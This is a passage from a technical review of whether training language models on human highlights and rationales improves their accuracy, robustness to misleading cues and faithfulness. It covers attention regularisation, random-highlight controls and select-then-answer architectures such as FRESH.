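Students should see no marks at test time. Otherwise, a teacher could mark the first word of every negative text and the second word of every positive one. A student would then predict the teacher's outputs perfectly without learning anything about the texts.

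When the teachers are human annotators and the labels are correct, agreement with the teacher is the same thing as accuracy. These are the results for BERT-base on Zaidan's film reviews:

| Training reviews | Labels only | Joint training | Attention regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |

Attention regularisation did much better than joint training at every training-set size, but its advantage over labels alone shrank from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the number of reviews doubled. Highlights probably helped more because the baseline was low. Without highlights, BERT-base scored 81.1% after 1,200 reviews, while the 2007 classifier, which ignores word order, had reached 86.9% after 800, although the test sets may differ.

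The same framework can rank automatic explanation methods, with a model as the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven methods on classification, and student models learned the most from attention and integrated gradients (which scores words by how the model's output responds to changes in them). LIME was among the least useful, although it had the best comprehensiveness on six of ERASER's seven datasets. Evidently, a method can be good at finding words whose removal changes a model's answers without being much help to another model in predicting those answers.

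### Why copying the annotators gains so little

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), in *What to Learn, and How*, write that attempts to train on rationales have generally failed to improve accuracy significantly. They investigated why, using select-then-answer models made of two copies of BERT. The simplest way to use human marks in such a model is to penalise the selector for every word on which it disagrees with the annotator. In the table, "recall" is the share of human-marked words that the selector finds.

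| | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of BERT on the full text | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy with a selector that copies annotators | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy of the best modified model | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| Recall of the copying selector | 52.9% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Recall of the best modified model | 78.4% | 79.1% | 86.2% |
| Recall needed to beat the full text | about 60% | over 90% | over 90% |

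Training models to copy the annotators' highlights lowered accuracy on two datasets and raised it by half a point on the third. Yet the human highlights in MultiRC do contain useful information. BERT's accuracy rose from 68% to 74% when it received them in place of the full text.

To see how good a selector has to be, Carton and colleagues removed words at random from the human rationales. The rationales kept their advantage over the full text until about 40% of their words were missing; the 60% in the table is the share that remained. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

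One of their examples shows why. A passage about a birthday party says that Susan has five friends and called all of them, and the question is how many people she called. The predictor can't answer if the selector misses the sentence with "five", but it can ignore an extra sentence about thank-you cards.

Recall therefore matters more than precision, the share of selected words that people marked. Suppose an annotator marks ten words and a selector picks twenty, including eight of the ten. Its recall is 80% and its precision only 40%, but the predictor probably still has the evidence it needs. The simple penalty, however, treats a missed word and an unnecessary word as equally bad. On MultiRC, the copying selector missed nearly half of the marked words, so it isn't surprising that it failed to help.

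Carton and colleagues tried four changes:

- They made it up to five times as costly to miss a marked word as to select an unmarked one.
- The selector had to choose whole sentences.
- Instead of hiding the unselected words from the predictor, they tagged every word as important or unimportant and left all of them visible.
- They ignored human rationales from which BERT could not answer correctly.

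The best combinations gained 3.1 points over ordinary BERT on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, though the e-SNLI gain was not statistically significant. The MultiRC gain was about half the gain from the human rationales themselves. Heavier penalties for missed words helped on MultiRC and FEVER, while whole-sentence selection clearly helped only on MultiRC. The fourth change either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because it left the selector with less training data.

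These gains may be somewhat inflated, because each winning model was the best of 72 (36 for e-SNLI). But luck alone is unlikely to explain the gain on MultiRC, where the reported p-value of 2 in 10 million stays far below the usual threshold even when multiplied by 72.

All three winning models used tags, so their predictors could read the whole text. This makes the answer less dependent on the selector's mistakes, but it also removes the guarantee that the answer came from the selected words, a drawback Carton and colleagues acknowledge. Their best results show that human highlights can improve answers, but those results come from models whose own highlights are weaker as explanations.

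### What the model could have learned without help

Hase and Bansal used their artificial task to find out when explanations help. Each example is a row of 20 numbers, and its label depends on whether one number, say 80, appears more often than another, say 40. A code at the start of the row stands for two pairs of numbers, and an indicator shows which pair to count. The explanation lists both pairs. For a new row, the model can look up explanations from its training data, but it isn't given one for the row itself.

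With only a few codes and many examples of each, the model worked out the rule from the labels and did as well as if it had been told the rule. With 500 codes and ten examples of each, its accuracy was about 62%. Letting the model look up explanations raised accuracy to over 98%, while giving it ten times as many labelled examples raised it to 87%. Explanations helped so much here because the labels alone didn't give the model enough information to work out the rule.

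The explanations also had to apply to other examples, and the model needed a way to find the relevant ones. When Hase and Bansal removed the code from the input, accuracy with lookup fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

Even correct information can fail to improve accuracy if the model can't use it. Explanations that listed both pairs of numbers raised accuracy above 99%. Explanations that listed only the pair to be counted left it at around 75%, although a person would find them clearer, because the model processed that pair as two more numbers at the end of a row.

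Highlights in film reviews meet these conditions quite well. A mark on "boring" applies to every other review that contains the word, and a few hundred labels are not enough to teach a model all the words that matter. In e-SNLI, a mark on "sits" and "laying" applies to few other sentence pairs. The dataset also has about 549,000 labelled training pairs, so highlights have less to add. These differences probably help explain why the gains in these studies range from 6.0 points with 600 reviews to 0.4 points on e-SNLI, although the tasks and methods differ too.

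The accuracy gain from highlights does not always shrink with more data. In Zaidan and colleagues' experiments, it grew from 2.4 points with 800 reviews to 3.7 with 1,600. By then, their simple classifier was learning little from additional labels, but each new review also added new highlights.

### Marking evidence or labelling more texts

Highlights are worth paying for only if spending the same money on labelling more texts would not improve accuracy more. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators and found that marking phrases as well as choosing a label took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long as choosing a label alone. The increase is fairly modest for most of them because an annotator has to read the review and notice the evidence anyway. The two paid annotators took almost as long to add highlights to reviews that already had labels as to do both jobs at once.

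If highlighting doubles the cost, 800 highlighted reviews cost as much as 1,600 plain ones. Training on the 800 gave 89.3% accuracy and training on the 1,600 gave 88.5%, a difference of fewer than two test reviews. Pruthi and colleagues found similar results, with 81.5% from 600 highlighted reviews and 81.1% from 1,200 plain ones. On film reviews, highlighting therefore roughly breaks even at double the cost, and would not have been worthwhile at 4.5 times the cost.

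Highlighting only some of the reviews is a better bargain. With highlights on 400 of 800 reviews, at about the price of 1,200 plain ones, Zaidan and colleagues' classifier reached 89.2%. Software might make the highlights cheaper still. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that automatically generated rationales were just as helpful as human ones. That is good news for budgets, but it raises the question of how much of the original gain came from human judgement. (Controls with random highlights address part of that question.)

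In the largest direct comparison, adding labelled reports worked better than adding highlights. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, trained models to identify which of 69 primary sites a cancer came from, using pathology reports. They started with 87,252 labelled reports and added either 96,679 highlights by specialists or the same number of new labelled reports. Each highlight, about 14 words long on average, became a separate training example. In preliminary tests, this had worked better than using the highlights to guide attention or to label individual words.

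| Training data | Standard model: accuracy | Standard model: macro F1 | Extended model: accuracy | Extended model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| Reports and highlights | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Adding new reports gave better results than adding highlights on every measure. For the extended model, which has an additional attention component that works on phrases, the difference was small in macro F1, a measure that gives rare cancers the same weight as common ones. Adding just a few highlights, up to 1,000 for each of ten common cancer sites, generally lowered overall performance.

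Metzner and colleagues conclude that annotators should label new reports if accuracy is the goal. That advice is sound if a highlight takes about as long as a label, but they did not measure how long either took. Marking one short phrase in a report that a specialist is already reading may be much quicker than starting on a new one. For the standard model, highlighting would have to be very quick to be the better use of time, since the new reports added 1.8 points of accuracy and the highlights only 0.3. Highlights make more sense when there are no more reports to label, as Metzner and colleagues also recognise.

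The researchers had hoped that highlights would at least make the model's attention resemble a specialist's. Highlights did increase the overlap between the two, but for attention to individual words, additional reports increased it about as much.

### Training large language models

Most of these results come from older models. The film-review and reading-comprehension experiments used a linear classifier from 2007, BERT from 2018 or T5, a text-generating model from 2019. Metzner and colleagues' experiment is recent, but they chose Clinical Longformer, a smaller model for medical text, partly because repeatedly fine-tuning a large language model would have cost more.

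The closest tests on large language models use free-text rationales instead of highlights. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compares several ways of training on them. When the trained models answered directly, without writing their reasoning first, only one method, Align, consistently beat training on labels alone. The paper attributes much of the difference to whether a method stays strongly focused on learning the label. Simple supervision in Carton and colleagues' experiments may have had a similar problem, since it rewarded the selector for matching annotators even where that didn't help predict the answer.

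*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* also reports that training on rationales sometimes made models worse, and links the effect's size and direction to the task's difficulty. Neither paper tests words marked in the input, so both give only indirect evidence about highlights. If Hase and Bansal are right, highlights are most likely to help a current model on specialised tasks with few labelled examples, where the model can't already infer what counts as evidence.

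## Training on human highlights: new domains and misleading cues

A model can give the right answers for bad reasons, and an ordinary test won't reveal it. Ross, Peters and Marasović found in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) that in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, pairs that contain the word "sleeping" are contradictions far more often than chance would predict. A model that picks up this pattern will do well on SNLI's test pairs, which share it. To see whether highlights make a model rely on better reasons, researchers have to test it on texts where such patterns are missing or point to the wrong answer.

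### Sentence pairs from other sources

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each consisting of a premise and a hypothesis. Models often take a shortcut by guessing the label from the hypothesis alone.

The researchers used attention regularisation, with targets that combined the annotators' highlights with the words in their free-text explanations. In one pair, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator explained that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. Four content words in the pair also appear in the explanation ("dog" twice, "swims" and "sleeping"), so each gets a target of 0.25. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these targets and the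 model's attention.

BERT's final layer has twelve attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Stacey and colleagues first applied the penalty to one head at a time, then kept it on the three heads where it helped most. The table shows average accuracy over 25 training runs.

| Test set | What it contains | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Pairs from the same source as the training data | 89.77% | 90.17% |
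| SNLI-hard | SNLI pairs that a model gets wrong from the hypothesis alone | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MNLI | Pairs from other kinds of text | 72.40% | 73.28% |
| HANS | Pairs in which shared words or sentence structure mislead | 56.83% | 58.42% |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models | 31.81% | 31.41% |

The gains on SNLI-hard and MNLI were about twice the gain on ordinary SNLI pairs, as one would expect if the explanations weakened a shortcut, but they were small. On SNLI-hard, the explanations removed about one in 26 of the model's errors. The HANS gain was not significant after a correction for testing seven datasets, and the model's 58% accuracy there is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. ANLI accuracy did not improve.

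Better accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee better accuracy on new domains. Stacey and colleagues also tested LIREx, a larger pipeline that writes explanations and uses them to answer. Its accuracy rose by 1.02 points on SNLI but fell by 0.85 on MNLI.

### Reviews of other things

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined more kinds of change between training and test data. They trained BigBird, a model that can process long texts, on SST's short film-review excerpts and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and the long film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. They also trained a second set of models on e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI.

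Their penalties acted on the model's attention, on a gradient score that works much like integrated gradients, or on word scores from a trained component, which generally did worse. Pairing each of these with six ways to measure the distance from the human highlights made 18 combinations. The table shows three of them, with accuracy for reviews and macro F1 × 100 for sentence pairs.

| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
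|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient, order only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

The last row uses a looser penalty, which only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones. This penalty gave the best MNLI result in the study but lowered accuracy on all three unfamiliar kinds of review. Scores on familiar data are little help in choosing a penalty, so a developer would need some unfamiliar data.

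Joshi and colleagues report no significant gains on familiar data but many on unfamiliar data, and name the gradient model with absolute error as an example. But none of that model's four gains on unfamiliar data is significant when the test the paper describes is applied to the published averages and spreads. Each model was run only three times, and the labels-only model's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points on the long film reviews. The rise on MNLI from 46.2 to 55.3 is significant by the same test, but it is the best of 18 attempts.

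Another test used contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a text that may change the right answer. A model that relies on the right evidence should classify both versions correctly. For film reviews, attention regularisation with absolute error raised the share of cases where it did so from 73.9% to 81.3%. For sentence pairs, it raised accuracy on the edited versions from 43.7% to 52.5%, but the share of cases with both versions correct rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%. It is therefore doubtful that the extra correct answers came from better recognition of how the two sentences relate.

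The sentiment gains may not have needed anyone to highlight individual reviews. Joshi and colleagues replaced the highlights with general lists of positive and negative words, marking any listed word wherever it appeared. With the gradient score and absolute error, accuracy on the long film reviews was 95.8% with the lists and 95.5% with the highlights. This is less surprising than it sounds, because SST's highlights also come from an algorithm that looks for strong sentiment. Both versions tell the model to look at sentiment words. That is useful advice for any review, but it says little about the value of an annotator's reasons for a particular label. (On synthetic tests of specific abilities, such as handling negation, the lists did worse, and only one of the models trained with them beat the labels-only model.)

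### What a control can prove

Attention regularisation gives the model information about which words matter, but it also restricts how training can set the attention weights. These comparisons can't separate the two effects. The restriction might help even if the target words were useless. A large model trained on few examples can memorise them, including their chance patterns, and anything that makes memorising harder may improve its answers on new texts.

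A control keeps the restriction and takes away the information. Let B be the score with labels only, H the score with human highlights and C the score with the same number of meaningless marks. Then:

H − B = (C − B) + (H − C)

The left side is the gain papers usually report. Of that gain, C − B comes from the restriction, and H − C depends on marking the right words.

Stacey and colleagues ran a control that shuffled the target values within each sentence. Accuracy on SNLI-hard was 79.36% with labels only (B), 80.15% with human highlights (H) and 78.84% with shuffled targets (C). The 0.79-point gain from highlights therefore combines a 0.52-point loss from the restriction with a 1.31-point gain from the right words. Accuracy with shuffled targets was also below the labels-only level on SNLI and MNLI.

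This is good evidence that the words mattered, but H − C measures the value of the right words only if meaningless marks are harmless. Marks that pull attention away from useful words may do harm, which would make the human highlights look more informative than they are. The shuffled targets were at a further disadvantage if they were applied to the same three heads, which Stacey and colleagues had chosen because human explanations helped there.

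### Random words often work as well

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) focused on random highlights as a control. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, to judge sentiment, detect hate speech and identify a comment's stance on a topic. For each text, they randomly picked as many words as humans had marked, avoiding the marked words where possible. This control is harsh because the model has to attend to words that the annotator did not consider evidence.

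These are macro F1 scores on Yelp reviews for BERT models trained on film reviews. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each score is an average of three runs.

| Film reviews in training | Labels only | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1,472 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 500 reviews, human highlights raised the score by 0.27 and random words raised it by 0.25. With the whole dataset, neither made much difference. Results with other penalties were mixed at 500 reviews. Human highlights did better with squared error (0.79 against 0.69), but random words did better with absolute error (0.72 against 0.64).

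The labels-only model is a weak baseline here. Its score at 500 reviews has a standard deviation of 0.17 over the three runs, so at least one run probably failed. A model that gives every review the same label scores about 0.33 on a balanced test, and several of the averages for small datasets are close to that. Regularisation may have helped mainly by preventing failed runs. When training succeeds, BERT reaches about 0.8 with or without highlights, which leaves little room for better-chosen words to improve the score.

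The penalty brought no general improvement on unfamiliar hate-speech data. When DeBERTa trained on all the film reviews, the penalty lowered its score on one set of difficult sentiment sentences from 0.70 to 0.49 when it used human highlights and to 0.43 when it used random words.

Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute most of the gains to noise that hinders overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. To test this, they trained models on texts with shuffled labels. Because these labels no longer relate to the texts, a model can reduce its training error only by memorising. The labels-only BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps, but the regularised models did not. Their error curves looked much the same with human highlights as with random words.

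The experiment shows that the penalty makes memorising harder. It is reasonable to guess that this caused the better Yelp scores, because the gains disappeared with more data, but the experiment doesn't show that. Herrewijnen and colleagues tried a penalty that spreads attention evenly over all words, and it did about as well as no penalty, so not every restriction helps.

Data size may explain why meaningless marks helped in this study and hurt in the one by Stacey and colleagues. A model with 200 reviews can easily memorise them, so making that harder helps overall, even if the marks misdirect some of the model's attention. With 550,000 sentence pairs, there is less to gain from preventing memorisation, and the misdirected attention mostly does harm. However, the tasks also differ, and neither study varied data size enough to settle this.

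### Planting a cue in the punctuation

Ordinary datasets contain many cues, and nobody knows exactly which ones a model uses. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore added a cue of their own to 25%, 50% or 75% of a set of 500 film reviews. In the altered positive reviews, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark. In the altered negative ones, they changed every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark. A model could then predict the label of an altered review from its punctuation alone.

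Each model then faced three tests. The first had the same cue as the training data, the second had the cue flipped so that positive reviews were full of question marks, and the third had normal punctuation. The random-word control never selected exclamation or question marks. These are BERT's macro F1 scores with the squared-error penalty:

| Share of training reviews altered | Test | Labels only | Human highlights | Random words |
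|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Flipped cue | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 25% | Normal punctuation | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Flipped cue | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Normal punctuation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 75% | Flipped cue | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Normal punctuation | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Every model in the table scored 1.00 when the cue matched the training data. A score of zero with the cue flipped means the model got every review wrong.

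Human highlights helped much more than random words here. With 75% of the reviews altered, the labels-only BERT had learned so little about film reviews that it scored 0.55 on reviews with normal punctuation, only slightly better than guessing. Human highlights raised the score to 0.83, while random words raised it to 0.57.

But the flipped-cue scores stay very low. The best, 0.27, is well below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model still followed the punctuation most of the time when it conflicted with the words. At 75%, the model scored 0.83 on normal text and 0.01 on flipped cues. The highlights seem to have helped BERT learn a second, better way to judge a review, which it used only when the punctuation was uninformative. This helps if the cue disappears after deployment, but not if it reverses.

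Squared error also gives the most favourable results. With 75% altered, human words scored 0.82 on normal punctuation and random words 0.62 with the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The scores were 0.78 and 0.43 with absolute error, and 0.76 and 0.77 with a penalty on the order of the words. The published spreads help little in judging these gaps, because BERT's spread on normal punctuation is zero in every condition, which is hard to believe for scores averaged over three runs.

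DeBERTa depended less on the cue to begin with. With 25% altered, it scored 0.51 on flipped cues from labels only, 0.73 with human highlights and 0.52 with random words, using absolute error. The spreads over three runs were large (0.24 to 0.34), so the advantage is uncertain. (With squared error, the published DeBERTa scores for human and random words are identical throughout, which looks like a mistake.)

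Herrewijnen and colleagues found that human highlights were more effective against the flipped cue when the attention penalty had more weight (a larger λ). A developer who knows about a cue could therefore increase λ, but one who doesn't would probably choose λ by accuracy on data like the training data, where a model can score perfectly by following the punctuation.

### Whether the models used the highlighted words

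If highlights improve a model's reasons, the highlighted words should have more influence on its answers. Stacey and colleagues offer attention as evidence of this. The premise and the marker after it received 22.9% of the final layer's attention in their ordinary BERT, and 50.9% when the penalty applied to all twelve heads. This increase proves little, because the penalty trained the model to produce it. The premise's share also rose in the layer below, from 31.1% to 54.2%, which is more interesting because the penalty did not apply there.

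*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2025) compares attention with other ways of scoring words. The scores below are for a sentiment model on SST. Each is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 50.

| How the words were scored | Ordinary training | Attention regularisation |
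|---|---|---|
| Attention | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI, which tracks each word's contribution through the layers | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Attention changed greatly, ALTI changed somewhat, and the other two hardly changed. A developer who looked only at attention would think the model had completely changed how it processes a sentence. A more modest interpretation is that training met the target on the measure the penalty used and left most of the computation unchanged.

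Herrewijnen and colleagues found a similar result with SHAP, which estimates a word's importance by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the output changes. In the planted-cue experiment with 75% of reviews altered, training on human highlights raised BERT's overlap with the annotators (where 0.5 is chance) from 0.49 to 0.69 when measured by attention, but only from 0.54 to 0.55 when measured by SHAP.

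They suggest that either the penalty changes the model's decisions only subtly or SHAP misses the change. The change was not subtle on reviews with normal punctuation, where the model's score rose by 0.28. But if SHAP was run on reviews that contained the cue, its finding of almost no difference may be accurate, because both models still relied on the punctuation in those reviews.

Word-scoring methods provide little evidence that regularised models rely more on the highlighted words. Better evidence comes from the models' answers on texts where good and bad reasons lead to different labels.

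### Shuffling written explanations

Researchers can also run the control with free-text explanations by pairing each example with another example's explanation. Ross and colleagues trained six models, ranging from 140 million to 774 million parameters, to write an answer followed by an explanation for sentence pairs and common-sense questions.

They searched the training data for words that predict a label and used them to pick out "hard" test examples, where those words point to the wrong answer. The hard set for sentence pairs has 333 examples. With 1,000 training examples, accuracy on it changed as follows:

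| Model | Labels only | Change with the right explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.9% | +1.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT2-medium | 47.6% | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| BART-large | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| T5-large | 75.5% | −0.4 | −2.6 |

The right explanations did better than shuffled ones for all four models, so their content mattered. But this comparison somewhat overstates their benefit, because a model that trains on shuffled explanations has to follow a correct label with a sentence about something else, which could easily interfere with learning the task. The improvement over training on labels alone is a better measure of the practical benefit, and it is much smaller.

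HANS was an exception. Shuffled explanations raised T5-large's accuracy on it by 3.0 points, while unshuffled ones lowered it by 1.1. All these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are probably weak evidence of why the models chose their answers.

The content of the explanations mattered for common-sense questions too. Explanations of why the right option was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1. The explanations of wrong options are longer, but cutting them to the maximum length of the other kind did not help. GPT2-medium, however, gained a little from both kinds.

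With more training data, some of the gains became losses. Ross and colleagues report that BART-base gained 1.4 points on the hard sentence pairs with 1,000 training examples, but lost 4.5 with 10,000 and 2.8 with 100,000. Larger models in the same family generally benefited more or lost less. These results concern writing explanations, a different task from marking words, but they suggest that human reasons can also make a model less robust.

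### Human judgement or just a restriction

The formula for H, B and C lets us compare the controls side by side. Gains are in percentage points, except for the film reviews, where they are in hundredths of F1.

| Experiment | Training examples | Gain over labels only (H − B) | From the restriction (C − B) | From the right content (H − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues, SNLI-hard | 550,000 | +0.79 | −0.52 | +1.31 |
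| Stacey and colleagues, MNLI | 550,000 | +0.88 | −1.04 | +1.92 |
| Herrewijnen and colleagues, film reviews to Yelp | 500 | +27 | +25 | +2 |
| Herrewijnen and colleagues, 75% planted cue, normal punctuation | 500 | +28 | +2 | +26 |
| Ross and colleagues, hard sentence pairs, BART-large | 1,000 | +2.04 | −2.51 | +4.55 |

The view that the restriction alone matters fits only the third row. Even there, equal scores don't prove that the model ignored the content of the highlights, because human and random highlights could have led to scores of about 0.8 for different reasons. But a study that reports a gain from highlights on a few hundred examples, without a random-word control, has not shown that human judgement caused the gain. This is a problem for much of the earlier evidence on small datasets, including the gains on film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues found with attention regularisation.

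What people highlighted mattered most when a cue dominated the training data and the highlights marked other words. Punctuation is an unusually easy case, however, because no annotator would cite an exclamation mark as the reason a review is positive. Gender words in a surgeon's biography are similar, because an annotator asked about the person's job would probably leave them unmarked.

Many cues are harder to separate from the evidence. In the pair about the dog, the annotator's explanation rightly includes "sleeping", since a dog can't sleep while it swims. But "sleeping" is also one of the words that most strongly predict a contradiction in SNLI, regardless of the premise. Attention regularisation gives the word more weight, and the model may use it together with "swims" or only rely more on the shortcut. Planting a cue in the words that annotators mark would test this, but Herrewijnen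 and colleagues planted theirs only in the punctuation.

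## Models that select evidence first and answer from it alone

When a model reads the whole text, its highlight can leave out words that decided the answer, as happened with the network whose highlights concealed its use of gender words. A select-then-answer model partly prevents this, because its predictor receives only the rationale. This restriction usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Words outside the rationale can also still influence the answer, because the selector reads the whole text when choosing the rationale.

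### A selector and a predictor

The design comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. The selector is a neural network that reads the whole text and outputs a mask z, with a 1 for every word to keep and a 0 for every word to drop. The predictor is a second network that receives only the kept words. Both learn without human rationales, by minimising the average of this cost:

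cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here y is the right answer and ŷ is the prediction, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The λ₁ term penalizes every kept word. The λ₂ term penalizes every switch in the mask between keeping and dropping words, so scattered words incur a larger penalty than a phrase of the same length.

One beer review with five stars for appearance mentions "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". If λ₁ is 0.0003 and λ₂ is 0.0006, which are among the values Lei and colleagues used, the penalty for keeping those six words is 6 × 0.0003 for length plus 2 × 0.0006 for the switches at either end, or 0.0030. Keeping six isolated words instead would cause twelve switches and raise the penalty to 0.0090. This difference matters because a good full-text model's squared error on these reviews averages 0.0087, which corresponds to about half a star.

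A yes-or-no mask is hard to train. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how the error would change if a weight moved slightly, then moving the weight in the direction that reduces the error. But a slight rise in the selector's score for "ruby" usually leaves the mask unchanged, until at some point it adds the whole word. Trying every mask is also impractical, because the average review has 145 words, which allows 2¹⁴⁵ masks, or more than 10⁴³.

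Lei and colleagues therefore had the selector give each word a probability. During training they sampled a few masks from these probabilities, computed the loss for each, and adjusted the selector to make masks with a low loss more likely. The method is noisy because the loss is computed for the whole mask, so if a mask keeps both "ruby" and "the" and the prediction is good, the two words get equal credit. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, 2019) replaced the sampled choices with variables that ordinary training can adjust, and got a lower error on the same reviews.

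### What the beer reviews measured

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate, among other things. Annotators had labeled each sentence in 994 of the reviews with the aspect it covers. The table gives the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Each method kept about 13% of the words for appearance and about 7% each for smell and palate.

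| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, highest-weighted words | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

These are good results for a model trained without any marked words, but they only show that the selector found the right topic, because any word from the right sentence counts as correct, even "the".

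Lei and colleagues also chose training data that made the task easier. A beer's ratings for different aspects tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so words about smell help to predict the rating for appearance. To keep the model from relying on words about the wrong aspect, they trained it on the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings diverged the most. Developers can select data this way only if they know about the correlation in advance.

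A second task was to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Search quality, measured by mean average precision, was 53.0% with the full body of each question, up to 55.6% with selected words, and 60.0% with titles alone. The selector could also pick words from the titles, so some of its advantage over the full bodies may have come from those words.

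### Training the parts separately

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found that joint training was unstable. They rebuilt the 2016 model with BERT and ran it five times on short film-review excerpts, changing only the random starting point. Its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Both this model and the one by Bastings, Aziz and Titov tended to keep either the entire text or none of it.

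Their alternative, FRESH, never trains the two parts together:

1. Train an ordinary model on full texts and score each word by that model's attention or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new predictor on the kept words only.

The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful to the first model, because nobody uses that model's answers. They only have to identify words that the new predictor can answer from.

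The table shows macro F1 for the best variant of each method. AG News is a collection of news articles that the model sorts by topic.

| Dataset | Average words | Share kept | Full text | Joint training (2016 design) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
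| Movie Reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

On average, FRESH scored about four points lower than models given the full text, and joint training scored ten points lower. The comparison slightly favors FRESH, because it had four variants to choose from and joint training had two. Jain and colleagues also cut the jointly trained model's selections to the fixed length at test time, which may have given its predictor fragments unlike those it had trained on.

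The loss depends partly on how much text remains. A fifth of an SST excerpt is three or four words, often too few to convey a mixed opinion. Thirty per cent of a film review is over 200 words, and almost any 200 words of a review show whether the writer liked the film. When Jain and colleagues tested this with people, readers labelled 84 of 100 reviews correctly from a random unbroken span of that length, compared with 92 from FRESH's spans and 99 from human rationales. On MultiRC the corresponding numbers were 65, 69 and 87. A predictor can therefore score close to the full-text model on film reviews without a very good selector.

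### Setting the length in advance

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, kept joint training but changed the penalty on length. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that retains as little of the input as possible while still predicting the answer. In their model the compressed version is a set of whole sentences, and the training loss, averaged over sampled masks, is:

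L = −log q(y | kept sentences) + β Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

q is the probability the predictor gives to the right answer, pⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence j, and π is the share of sentences the developer wants to keep. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With π at 0.2, a sentence with a probability of 0.2 adds nothing to the sum, one with 0.9 adds 1.15, and one with 0.02 adds 0.15. Because the penalty grows as pⱼ moves away from π in either direction, certainty is worthwhile only for sentences that affect the answer.

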